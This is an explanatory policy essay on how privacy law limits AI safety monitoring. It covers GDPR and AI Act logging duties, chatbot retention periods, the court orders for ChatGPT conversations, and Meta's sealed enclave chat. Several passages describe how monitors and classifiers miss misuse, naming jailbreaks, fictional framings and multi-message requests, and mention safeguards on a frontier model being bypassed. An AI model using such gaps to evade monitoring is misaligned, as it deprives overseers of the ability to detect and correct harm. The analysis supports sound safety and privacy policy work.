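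Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states and collective agreements set more specific rules for employees' data. These rules must protect employees' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly when they cover monitoring systems or data transfers within a corporate group. In a 2023 case about livestreamed school lessons, the EU Court of Justice considered a rule from the German state of Hesse and held that a national rule is not "more specific" if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions.

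In December 2024, in a case about a company that had moved staff data to a cloud service, the Court added that a works agreement must also comply with the rest of the GDPR. An AI developer and its works council can agree on sensible limits for monitoring, but they cannot make unlawful monitoring lawful or consent on behalf of the clients and relatives whose emails end up in the log.

### Words that no human wrote

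An agent has no right to privacy in any of the legal systems discussed here. But the law can still protect its messages because of the people they concern or the service that carries them.

If an agent emails a client, the mail service owes the message the same secrecy as one an employee typed. The Bundesnetzagentur does not count machine-to-machine services as interpersonal services, but an ordinary email service remains interpersonal even if software wrote some of the messages. Otherwise the service would have to work out who wrote each email before it knew whether it could read it, which would be odd. A dedicated machine-to-machine service that carries data between two agents is not an interpersonal service, but the company that provides the internet connection still owes confidentiality.

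An agent normally does not send its written reasoning to anyone. If the reasoning stays on the provider's or the employer's system, it is closer to a draft or a notebook than to a letter, so the secrecy of correspondence gives it little protection. The GDPR may give much more. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are personal data about the candidate, because opinions about a person count as well as facts. By the same logic, if an agent writes that a client "seems to be in financial trouble", that sentence is personal data about the client, even if it is wrong and no person ever held that opinion.

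She could in principle ask for a copy of it. The company would have to find the passages about her and protect other people's data and its own trade secrets, which is hard in a transcript that mixes many people's affairs.

Quotation makes the boundary harder to draw. If the agent copies three sentences from the client's email into its reasoning, they reveal as much there as they did in the mailbox. A company that restricts access to the mailbox but lets any engineer read the agent's reasoning leaves those sentences unprotected. The safer rule is to treat a quotation or close paraphrase as strictly as the message it came from. Automatic labels that record the source of each passage would help, but they are less reliable for paraphrases than for exact copies.

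### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs and have people supervise their AI systems, but only if those systems are high-risk. These duties could therefore serve as a legal basis for monitoring an agent only if it falls into that category. An agent that answers clients' emails would not normally be high-risk, but one that ranks job applications from the same mailbox would be. So would a tool intended for evaluating employees' performance and behaviour. A monitor bought to watch agents could therefore become high-risk if managers began to assess staff with it.

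According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must monitor how it works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. The text of the article, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets other laws override the six-month period, "in particular" data protection law, so the Act does not exempt employers from the GDPR.

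It also doesn't require a full copy of everyone's correspondence. The logs have to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system. For the design firm's agent, it might be enough to record that it opened a certain email at 10:14 and changed a bank account a minute later. Human oversight means someone can understand the system well enough to correct or stop it, which will sometimes require reading a message, but not all of them.

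None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. National Law Review confirms that the first date covers AI in employment. Until then, an employer cannot justify its logs by saying that the Act's high-risk rules require them.

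The law firm Cobalt points out that the Act's transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The client may therefore learn that software wrote the reply, but not that someone may read her email in a safety review.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

The most obvious measure is redaction, in which software replaces names, account numbers and medical details before a person reads the transcript. In the design firm's case, however, a reviewer who sees only that the agent changed "[account]" to "[account]" can't tell whether anything is wrong. Consistent labels, such as "account 1" and "account 2", would show that the account changed, but not that the new one belongs to a known fraudster. Redaction can also hide mistakes of identity, for instance if the agent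 sends a salary list to the wrong Anna and the software replaces both names with "employee". And redaction protects people imperfectly, because anyone who knows the client will know whose heart surgery she means.

A company can check what the agent did before reading what anyone wrote. It would look at which tools the agent used, how many files it opened and whether it wrote to an unfamiliar address, and read the content only if something looked unusual. This follows the distinction in *Bărbulescu* between the flow of communications and their content. The approach works well for an agent that suddenly downloads 5,000 files, but it would miss one that sends the right client a single email containing false information or another client's prices. It also means reviewers see the agent's reasoning later, even though that reasoning may show a problem before the agent acts.

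Fairness requires a company to tell correspondents about the agent and the monitoring, and doing so removes almost nothing from the log. The company can put a notice in its email signatures and on its contact page, but a new client's first message arrives before she has seen any signature. This matters in California because the Ninth Circuit held in *Javier* (2022) that visitors do not validly consent by agreeing to a privacy policy after a company has already recorded their data. Notice isn't consent under the GDPR either. Some correspondents who see the notice may leave out details or telephone instead, and then neither the agent nor the monitor receives information that could have shown a request to be genuine.

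The fourth option is to give the agent its own work account and keep it out of personal mailboxes. Israel's privacy authority recommends strict limits on agents' permissions, according to דוברוביצקי (2026), in *בלעדי*. This is probably the best place to start, because an agent that can't open a mailbox can't leak its contents or copy them into a log. However, the company loses some context. If a fraudster writes first to an employee's personal work address and then to the agent's account, the monitoring covers only the second part of the exchange. The company also learns less about how the agent would behave with wider access, which it would want to know before granting that access.

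Separate accounts work only if employees use them. An employee who finds the company's agent too limited, or its monitoring too intrusive, may forward work email to a private agent on their own phone. A provider that has no contract with the company would then hold the clients' messages, and the company would have no log of what the agent did with them.

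## How long may conversations be kept for safety, and who can then obtain them?

European law sets no maximum period for keeping a chatbot conversation. A provider may keep it for as long as a stated purpose requires, but must be able to justify that length of time. American federal law leaves the period almost entirely to the provider. In both places, people who have nothing to do with safety can obtain stored conversations. In the largest case so far, a New York court ordered OpenAI to give newspapers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and later another 88 million. Providers therefore have good reason to delete most text within weeks and to keep only a little information for longer, mainly about users they have banned.

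### What safety teams do with old records

Someone banned for planning violence can open a new account the same day. OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed the second account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker. To detect such accounts, a provider has to keep identifiers from the old account, such as the phone number, payment card or device, but it rarely needs what the user wrote.

Slow patterns are harder to find. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. If a fraudster asks for one suspicious letter every six weeks, a 30-day record will never contain two of those requests.

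After an attack or a large theft, investigators want to reconstruct what the user asked, what the model answered and what the provider's software missed. They need the full text, and nobody knows in advance which conversations will matter. Engineers also want old conversations to retrain their classifiers, especially those the software misclassified. Conversations flagged by mistake are the hardest to justify keeping, because they are harmless.

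### The storage limit and the right to erasure

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR lets a company keep data that identify people only for as long as its purposes require. The EU Court of Justice applied this rule in *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022). A Hungarian internet company had copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault and then forgotten to delete the copy. About 18 months later, a hacker accessed the database and told the company. The Court accepted that the company could make the copy, but not that it could keep it after finishing the tests and repairs. A provider that copies flagged chats into a training set for its classifiers should expect the same treatment.

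The other judgment, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, the German credit agency, which kept records of people's discharge from debt for three years although the public register deleted them after six months. The Court held that SCHUFA could not keep them longer than the register did. An industry's habit of keeping records for years is therefore a weak justification for keeping them that long.

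Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for instance when the company no longer needs the data or when the person objects and the company has no overriding grounds. The exceptions cover freedom of expression, duties under EU or national law, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims, but there is no general exception for safety.

Suppose a user asks a provider to erase a chat that a reviewer has confirmed as part of a dating scam. The provider can answer that it still needs the chat to recognise the scam if it returns, and that this need outweighs the user's objection. That argument is fairly strong after two months but much weaker after five years, when the scammers have probably changed their methods. If the reviewer decided that the flagged chat was not a scam, the provider has very little reason to refuse. The exception for legal claims can justify keeping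 a banned user's chats if that user threatens to sue, but not keeping everyone's chats in case somebody sues.

California also limits companies to keeping what is reasonably necessary, but there is no general federal rule. Some American laws instead require providers to keep data. A provider that reports child sexual abuse material must preserve the contents of the report for a year. The police can also, without a judge's approval, make a provider preserve a user's existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant.

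### What three providers publish

The table's periods for Anthropic come from its consumer help page as of July 2026 and its business page, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, as of June 2026. OpenAI's come from *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025, updated in October). Google's come from its Gemini and developer pages of 2025 and 2026.

| Record | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
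|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours if the user turns off Keep Activity |
| Deleted chat | Gone within 30 days | Gone within 30 days | Gone in about two months |
| Flagged or reviewed chat | Up to 2 years if flagged | No fixed period | Up to 3 years if a reviewer has read it |
| Classifier scores | Up to 7 years if flagged | No period stated for ChatGPT | No period stated for Gemini |
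| Business use through the API | 30 days | 30 days | 55 days |
| Zero retention for businesses | By agreement, with limits for the most capable models | By approval | By approval |

Companies give reasons for most of the short retention periods. Anthropic says it keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Google keeps conversations for 55 days to look for breaches of its rules. OpenAI's lawyer told the New York court in May 2026 that the company keeps even material marked for deletion for 30 days "so that we can go back". The lawyer's statement describes a use for the material but does not explain why 30 days is better than ten.

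Anthropic does not explain on either page why it needs to keep flagged text for two years or scores for seven, and Google does not explain its three-year period. The GDPR requires companies to publish either the retention period or the criteria for setting it, so leaving out the reasons may be legal, but companies must be able to justify the period if a regulator asks. Seven years looks especially hard to defend, because providers replace their classifiers often and a score from a 2026 classifier will be weak evidence about anyone in 2033.

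Companies can also change retention periods without much notice. Under a 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic kept users' feedback for ten years, but it has since cut that to five. The two-year period for flagged text then applied to consumer and trial services and now covers business customers too.

Even under a "zero retention" agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep content that breaks its rules. The 30-day rule for Anthropic's most capable models overrides such agreements. Customers who use those models through AWS, Amazon's cloud business, must agree to share data with Anthropic, or AWS blocks their requests. Anthropic later let some business customers use zero retention with its Fable models, but only for internal applications and for a limited time.

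In August, by contrast, OpenAI kept zero retention available for its most advanced models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). But OpenAI reserves the right in its developer documentation to withdraw zero retention from particular customers after written notice. It would then keep their content in encrypted logs that its staff may read only if the law requires it.

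### How a lawsuit suspended deletion

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other newspapers later sued too. They say ChatGPT reproduces their articles, so its answers are evidence. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit has to stop routine deletion of relevant material, even if it has promised its customers to delete it.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order* (2025) says that OpenAI resisted keeping everything at a hearing in January 2025, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world that provide for deletion requests. The newspapers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete the evidence. On 13 May the judge ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

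OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider her preservation order. It argued that the few conversations it had destroyed could hardly matter because it was already preserving tens of billions, according to *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (2025). She kept the order in place. When a ChatGPT user tried to join the case and called the order mass surveillance, she answered that an order to preserve documents is not mass surveillance.

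The order covered ordinary consumer accounts, including paid ones, and business customers who used the API without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI said it had never stored the data of zero-retention customers, so it had nothing to preserve. The Decoder reported that some companies that were not exempt saw the order as a possible breach of contract by OpenAI, because their confidential data would now stay on its servers.

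Until 26 September 2025, an American court order required OpenAI to keep new conversations, so European users' deleted chats stayed in storage. OpenAI still holds some data from April to September 2025 for the lawsuit, but it no longer holds conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom for that purpose. Such an order is not a duty under EU or national law, so OpenAI would have had to rely on the GDPR's exception for legal claims to keep the European chats. On its website, OpenAI raised the question of whether the order violated the GDPR but did not answer yes or no.

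A provider that keeps deleting conversations also takes a risk. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI continued to delete logs after the order, and that it had to replace more than a million conversations in an agreed sample because they had disappeared. These claims are not findings, but the judge had already said in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

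### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

The newspapers needed a separate order to obtain the preserved conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

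These conversations came from an earlier period than the deleted chats that the May order had preserved, and most were probably ones that users had left in their history.

OpenAI (2025) called this one of the largest transfers of private personal information a federal district court had ever ordered. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), the company argued that courts do not let people who sue Google dig through the e-mails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The comparison is partly fair, because almost none of these users were involved in the dispute. But OpenAI's model wrote the answers that the newspapers say infringe their copyright, while Google does not write its users' e-mails.

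District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review, he accepted that users have "sincere" privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the newspapers could use the rest. He also distinguished the case from one about wiretapped telephone calls, because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

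That last point is the weakest, because users who chose to write to a chatbot did not choose to share their conversations with the *New York Times*. Six months later, in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about location data, although that case concerned the police and the Constitution, not evidence in a civil lawsuit.

Judge Stein also refused to require the least intrusive method. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the logs first. American judges weigh the burden of producing evidence against its value, and conversations without any newspaper text could still help show whether OpenAI's use was fair. Under the GDPR, a company that wanted to read 20 million conversations would have to explain why a search would not be enough.

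De-identification was difficult. The sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, which the judge put at over a thousand per conversation. She called the result unusable. Lighter redaction preserves more evidence but also leaves in more personal information.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits. This brought the total to 108 million. She told the parties to agree on how to remove identifying details from the new logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the new logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles.

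Anthropic also agreed to produce five million conversations in another case. OpenAI complains that both the judge and the *Times* pointed to this.

### No privilege for chatbots

A legal privilege would let users keep a conversation out of court even if a copy exists. Altman has asked for one, but no legislature has created one, and courts have applied existing rules.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that he was under criminal investigation for fraud and asked Claude about defence strategies. Federal agents later found the conversations on his devices. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not protect them, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use it. The judge also noted that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' conversations and disclose them to the authorities, so Heppner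 could not expect confidentiality. A provider's right to monitor can therefore weaken its users' position in court, even if nobody at the company reads the chat.

In the same month, a federal judge in Michigan protected a woman's ChatGPT conversations in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. She was suing her former employer without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The judge relied on the work-product rule, which covers material that a party prepares for a lawsuit, and treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person. The two rulings can be reconciled because sharing a secret with any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, while work product normally loses its protection only if it reaches the opponent or is likely to.

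Neither ruling helps someone who tells a chatbot about depression or an affair. In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) describe a teenager who sued several social media companies over the harm their apps had done him. The companies' lawyers added intimate questions he had asked ChatGPT, including one about his father, to the court file.

*Washington Post* reporters found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years. In criminal cases, the logs often came from the user's own phone, because most people agree when the police ask to search it. On the night someone damaged 17 cars, a student in Missouri asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He let officers search his phone and later pleaded guilty. Shorter retention on the provider's servers would not have helped him if his phone could still show the chat.

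### Police, thieves and the case for keeping less

Police also ask the provider for user data. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still a tiny share of its users, but a single reverse prompt warrant could require it to search everyone's stored conversations.

Warrant requirements do not protect stored conversations from theft. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open on the internet containing more than a million log entries, including users' chats. A safety archive would be more attractive to thieves than an ordinary log, because the provider has already picked out the users who wrote about violence, abuse or suicide.

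Safety monitoring therefore creates some of the risk that the law tells providers to limit. The more often litigants, the police or thieves obtain safety records, the harder it is to argue that long storage is proportionate. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. The preservation order gives his view some support, because the customers it did not affect included those whose data OpenAI had never stored.

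The best argument against short retention is that it protects repeat offenders. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days will treat a man it banned for planning an attack as a new customer if he returns in the second month. It will also miss a fraudster who drafts one letter every six weeks. Deletion can hurt innocent users too. Someone banned over a scene from a novel who appeals two months later needs the conversation to show that it was fiction.

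I give this reply less weight because most of these tasks don't require keeping everyone's text. A provider can recognise a banned user by his phone number, detect a slow pattern from a series of scores, and decide an appeal from only the passages that led to the ban. The exception is investigating an unexpected attack. If nobody flagged the conversation at the time, the provider will lose it, along with the best chance of learning why the software missed it.

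### A schedule for an invented service

Suppose a European consumer chatbot handles a million conversations a day and uses the two classifiers from the earlier worked example. They flag about 18 conversations a day, of which reviewers confirm about eight. The service could keep its safety records for these periods:

| Record | Period |
|---|---|
| Text that nobody flagged | 30 days after the user sent it |
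| Flag that a reviewer dismissed, with its text | 14 days after the decision |
| Passages that a reviewer confirmed as serious misuse | 12 months |
| High classifier scores, without text | 6 months |
| Identifiers of users banned for serious misuse, with the reason | 2 years |

If a service keeps unflagged text for thirty days, it can find an attack spread over hundreds of prompts, and a fraud victim has some time to report the fraud. People should search this text only if software has found something in it. If most attacks turn out to take a week or less, the service should shorten the period.

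A service needs to keep a dismissed flag only long enough for a second reviewer to check a sample of the decisions. In the two weeks that the flag is kept, engineers can write invented conversations that fool the classifier in the same way and train it on those. The service can then publish the number of dismissed flags without keeping the names of the people concerned.

Keeping confirmed passages for twelve months leaves time for an appeal, a complaint to a regulator and a comparison with a similar scheme. Twelve months is also the longest that data on suspected child abuse may be kept under the EU's interim regulation, although that law probably does not apply to chatbots. If a dispute is still open after a year, the service can keep that file until the dispute ends.

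Keeping high scores for six months would show at least four of the fraudster's letters. Suicide-risk scores are health data, so the service should delete them along with the text after 30 days. It should also delete the score for any flag a reviewer dismisses, because otherwise dismissed flags would accumulate and make a crime writer look dangerous.

The service keeps identifiers longest because the main reason to keep records on anyone is to recognise banned users who return. It can store the identifiers as codes made with a secret key, so that it can recognise a phone number at registration without keeping a readable list, but the codes are still personal data. Two years is a guess, and the service should test it by checking how long banned users wait before returning. It should delete the identifiers of people banned for spam much sooner.

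Under this schedule, the safety records hold about 30 million unflagged conversations and 3,000 confirmed cases at any time. They would hold 730 million conversations if the service kept all text for two years. The schedule does not cover the chat history that users choose to save, which probably supplied most of the newspapers' 20 million conversations. The service should therefore also let users set old chats to delete automatically. The schedule also cannot prevent a court from suspending deletion. A 136-day order, like the one against OpenAI, would raise the 30 million to about 166 million. The service would then have to move the extra conversations to a separate store, deny its safety team access to them, and delete them when the order ends.

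## Can misuse be prevented if the provider cannot read the conversation?

A provider that cannot read a conversation can still stop its model from giving dangerous help, because software inside the sealed system can refuse a request or block an answer. But the provider can't notice that a particular user is dangerous, warn a victim or find out afterwards what went wrong. Neither EU nor American law clearly forbids or requires this design.

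### How the sealed system works

On 13 May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promises that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations". *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains that WhatsApp already encrypted messages between users end to end, but questions to Meta AI reached Meta's servers in readable form. Ordinary encryption could not keep these questions from Meta, because the model is too large to run on a phone, so a server has to decrypt the prompt to answer it.

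Meta therefore runs the model in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a server that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The server's operating system and Meta's administrators are not supposed to be able to see inside. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes what happens to a prompt:

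1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it is running the genuine WhatsApp app without identifying its owner.
2. The phone connects through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay knows the phone's network address but can't read the request, and Meta receives the encrypted request without the address.
3. The enclave's processor signs a statement of exactly which software is running inside, a step called attestation. The phone checks the statement against a log kept by a third company, Cloudflare, and sends nothing if they do not match.
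4. The phone encrypts the prompt with a temporary key that only it and the enclave have. Software in the enclave decrypts the prompt, the model writes an answer, and the enclave sends it back encrypted.
5. The enclave deletes its working data. It has no permanent storage, so the phone has to send the earlier messages again with every new question.

The protection depends on the security of the hardware and software behind it. Meta notes that AMD, which makes the processors, does not claim to prevent certain "side-channel" attacks, in which an attacker infers data from traces such as how a program uses the processor's memory. One outside audit found 28 problems, eight of them serious, and Meta fixed those eight before launch. Another found that users are anonymous only if Meta and the relay do not collude. Christakis and Swire conclude that the audits show the design is real but do not show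 that it is unbreakable.

Web searches also leave the enclave unencrypted. If the model needs current information, it writes a query of up to 100 characters, which goes to Meta and then to a search engine. Meta does not link the query to the user. Users can see the query and can turn searches off.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, uses the same basic design for AI tasks too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple makes both the phones and the server chips, whereas Meta depends on AMD and Nvidia for its hardware. Apple's users therefore have to trust fewer companies but place more trust in Apple. Apple introduced its system mainly for tasks such as summarising and rewriting text, which offer less scope for misuse than an open-ended conversation.

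### Which safety measures survive?

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which audited four chatbots, distinguishes safety trained into a model from filters the company adds around it. Both can work inside an enclave. A model trained to refuse questions about bomb-making will refuse them there too, and a classifier can block an answer the model should not have written or direct a suicidal user to a crisis line.

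Meta doesn't find out when this happens. It even hides how much data passes between the main program and the classifiers, because the amount might reveal a classifier's result.

When the provider cannot read conversations, blocking can work about as well at first as on an ordinary service, but it is harder to improve. Christakis and Swire point out that new jailbreaks, fictional framings and requests built up over many messages get past classifiers on any service. Engineers can look for these failures in an ordinary service's logs, but without access to conversations they depend on invented ones, outside testers and what users choose to report.

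Meta can still limit each account, but only in a weaker form. A phone can use an anonymous credential only a certain number of times, so Meta can cap a person's use without knowing who they are. This would slow an attacker who tries hundreds of variations of a prompt, but Meta could not tell that attacker from an innocent person who asks many questions. Meta AI also temporarily blocks users who repeatedly try to get around its safeguards. Since the enclave retains no data, such a block probably ends when the user starts a new chat, unless the phone enforces it.

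Users can still report an exchange, which sends that part of the conversation to Meta. Reporting helps when the model has given someone harmful advice, but rarely when the danger comes from the user, because nobody else sees the chat.

The mode accepted only text at launch, so Meta did not need to screen for known abuse images. If Meta allowed images, software in the enclave could compare them with fingerprints of known abuse images and refuse to process a match, but Meta would not know whom to report.

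### What is lost?

The case of the Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend shows most clearly what is lost when a provider cannot read conversations. After OpenAI reported him, local police identified the woman and found that he had sent her anonymous messages, according to TechSpot. If OpenAI had been unable to read the conversation, ChatGPT could still have urged him to get help, but OpenAI could not have alerted anyone.

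The Indonesian dating scam would also have been harder to stop. OpenAI found a group of accounts working together, but an enclave that handles each request separately would process each request for a love letter on its own. A provider that can't read conversations can't connect accounts by what people write in them, or recognise a banned user's habits.

Sealing the conversations might not have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI could read them and still did not call the police. But if they had been sealed, the company might never have learned that its reporting threshold had failed, and the families would have had no logs to demand.

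The same problem arises when the model harms the user. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, believes that people's questions to an AI should stay private, but he worries about a lack of accountability for the answers, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. If a user died after a chat the provider cannot read, their family might be unable to find out what the model had said. WhatsApp users can save a record of their messages and the AI's replies, but this feature is off by default.

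### Could the enclave release only a flag?

A compromise would be to keep conversations sealed unless a classifier finds signs of, for example, a planned attack. In the earlier worked example, the two classifiers together flag about 1,810 of 100 million conversations a day, or one in 55,000. The provider could open those and leave the rest out of reach of its staff, courts and thieves.

A flag sent without any text would achieve little, because fewer than half the flags in the example are correct and a provider can hardly call the police about a user without knowing what the user wrote. Reviewers would need an excerpt to check a flag and a name to act on it. Meta's relay and anonymous credentials are meant to hide that name, so Meta would have to undo part of its design or make the phone identify its owner.

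Even a flag sent without the message text would break end-to-end encryption in the strict sense. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) explain in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that outsiders must learn nothing about a message, not even its first letter or whether it contains a certain word. They accept AI processing of encrypted messages outside the user's device only if no third party can see the content or anything derived from it, and the content is used solely to fulfil the user's own requests. A classifier that reports the user fails both conditions.

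Their definition was written for messages between people. A chatbot provider could honestly make a weaker promise, that nobody will read a conversation unless software detects a planned attack, but it could not also promise, as Meta does, that no one can read it.

Apple proposed a similar compromise for photographs in 2021. Before uploading pictures to iCloud, iPhones would have compared them with fingerprints of known abuse images, and Apple's staff could have looked at the matches only once there were about 30. Security researchers and privacy groups objected, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

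One of their main objections was that a government could later demand searches for other material, such as political images, without users knowing. The same objection applies strongly to an enclave. Meta lets researchers inspect the programs it runs there but keeps its models and their standing instructions private. Researchers might therefore discover that flags were leaving the enclave but not what triggered them. An independent body could test each new classifier before the provider could use it, though users would then have to trust that body.

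False accusations are also more likely with conversations than with the photographs Apple planned to scan, because a classifier has to interpret what people write.

Other objections to scanning on a phone are weaker when applied to an enclave. Phone scanning uses people's own devices to monitor them and gives attackers a copy of the scanner to practise on. An enclave runs on the provider's server and examines conversations with the provider's own product. Attackers could still practise by seeing which prompts it refuses, but they could not examine the classifier's internals.

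### What can a court or regulator demand?

A provider can't hand over a conversation that it never had in readable form and that no longer exists. Christakis and Swire contrast this with ChatGPT's temporary chats, which disappear from the user's history but which OpenAI receives in readable form and may keep for up to 30 days. Police with a warrant or a newspaper's lawyers can obtain those copies. The digital rights group EFF argues that police need a warrant for chat logs, but when a provider can't read its users' chats, their privacy doesn't depend on a court agreeing with EFF.

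Some information is still available when the provider cannot read the conversation. WhatsApp can see that someone opened Incognito Chat, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). Meta also has ordinary account records and, for some features built on the same system, may see the user's network address. Police can still search the user's phone.

It is less clear whether a government could order a provider to change the design. The American law that requires telephone companies to make wiretapping possible excludes "information services", which probably include chatbots. Even telephone companies do not have to decrypt messages under that law if they lack the key. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government withdrew its request after finding another way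 in, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

Britain has a more direct power under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. With a judge's approval, ministers can require telecommunications operators to be able to remove encryption they have applied. Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from new British users in February 2025, after reports of a secret order under the Act. The Act defines operators broadly, so an order against a chatbot provider is conceivable. In Europe, users could cite *Podchasov* against an order that weakened everyone's protection. The EU's interim exclusion for encrypted messages would help them only if it covered chatbots.

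Most safety duties do not require a provider to read chats. The American and EU reporting duties depend on what a provider knows, so a provider that cannot read chats has less to report. Under the AI Act, the provider of a very capable model could test it before release and run filters in the enclave. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would more often learn about them from the news.

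Record-keeping duties are harder to reconcile with this kind of privacy. The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems would be difficult to meet with a system that retains nothing, although the business using it could keep its own log. From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report how often they referred users to crisis services. An enclave could release that total without revealing any conversation, but the provider would have to build in this function, and the total would have to cover enough users to avoid identifying any of them.

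The GDPR favours sealed systems, in which the provider cannot read conversations, but does not require them. Article 25 requires companies to design data protection into their products, taking account of cost and the state of the art. If sealed systems become cheap and common, a regulator could ask why a chatbot for people with depression does not use one. Providers without sealed systems may also find it harder to show that their staff need to read conversations if a competitor prevents similar misuse without reading them.

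Sealing also protects the provider from some lawsuits. Christakis and Swire note that the claims against chatbot companies depend on what the companies knew or should have known. Careful monitoring creates evidence that can be used against the provider, and a provider that seals its service has almost none. Plaintiffs could still argue that it should have foreseen the danger, but they would have to challenge the model's training, the classifiers' thresholds or the decision to seal the service.

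### Should the most capable models run where nobody can investigate?

Christakis argues for confidentiality by design because policies can change and courts can override them. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, he proposes a Sealed Mode that would rule out training and advertising based on the conversation, strictly limit storage, and allow human review only in narrow cases with the user's consent. In the second part of the paper, he points out that a conversation the provider can't read is also hard to refer to the police, obtain in a lawsuit or steal, but acknowledges that such a provider can't step in to prevent harm.

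He considers the case for encryption strongest in WhatsApp, where users already expect that the company can't read their messages. He regards encryption as an open choice for a standalone service such as ChatGPT or Claude.

Police would probably object that chats the provider cannot read hide evidence. In earlier disputes over encrypted messaging, Swire argued that police have never had so much other evidence, including location records, cloud backups and data about who contacts whom. This argument is persuasive when police are investigating a known suspect, but less so when a man's only warning sign is what he tells a chatbot, because police do not yet know whom to investigate.

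The objection is more serious for models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Britain's AI Security Institute got past GPT-5.6's safeguards. If an attacker did the same to safeguards inside an enclave, the provider might never discover the method and could not warn the victims. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models reflects this concern.

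The danger that sealing adds depends partly on what people can already run without supervision. Anyone with suitable hardware can use an open model privately and remove its safeguards. A sealed model of similar ability, with classifiers that the user can't switch off, is probably safer than an open one. But a sealed model far more capable than any open one would give attackers abilities they couldn't get from open models.

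A provider could therefore use a less capable model for sealed chats. Alternatively, the model in the enclave could decline detailed questions about pathogens and hacking and suggest that the user ask them in the ordinary mode. Neither approach would require a flag to leave the enclave. Some researchers would lose privacy for their work, but people could still talk in confidence about an illness, a debt or a marriage.

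This would not help with threats of violence. OpenAI's police referrals, about 200 in a quarter, give a rough idea of what would be lost if the company could not read any ChatGPT conversations, but it has not published how many involved a real danger.
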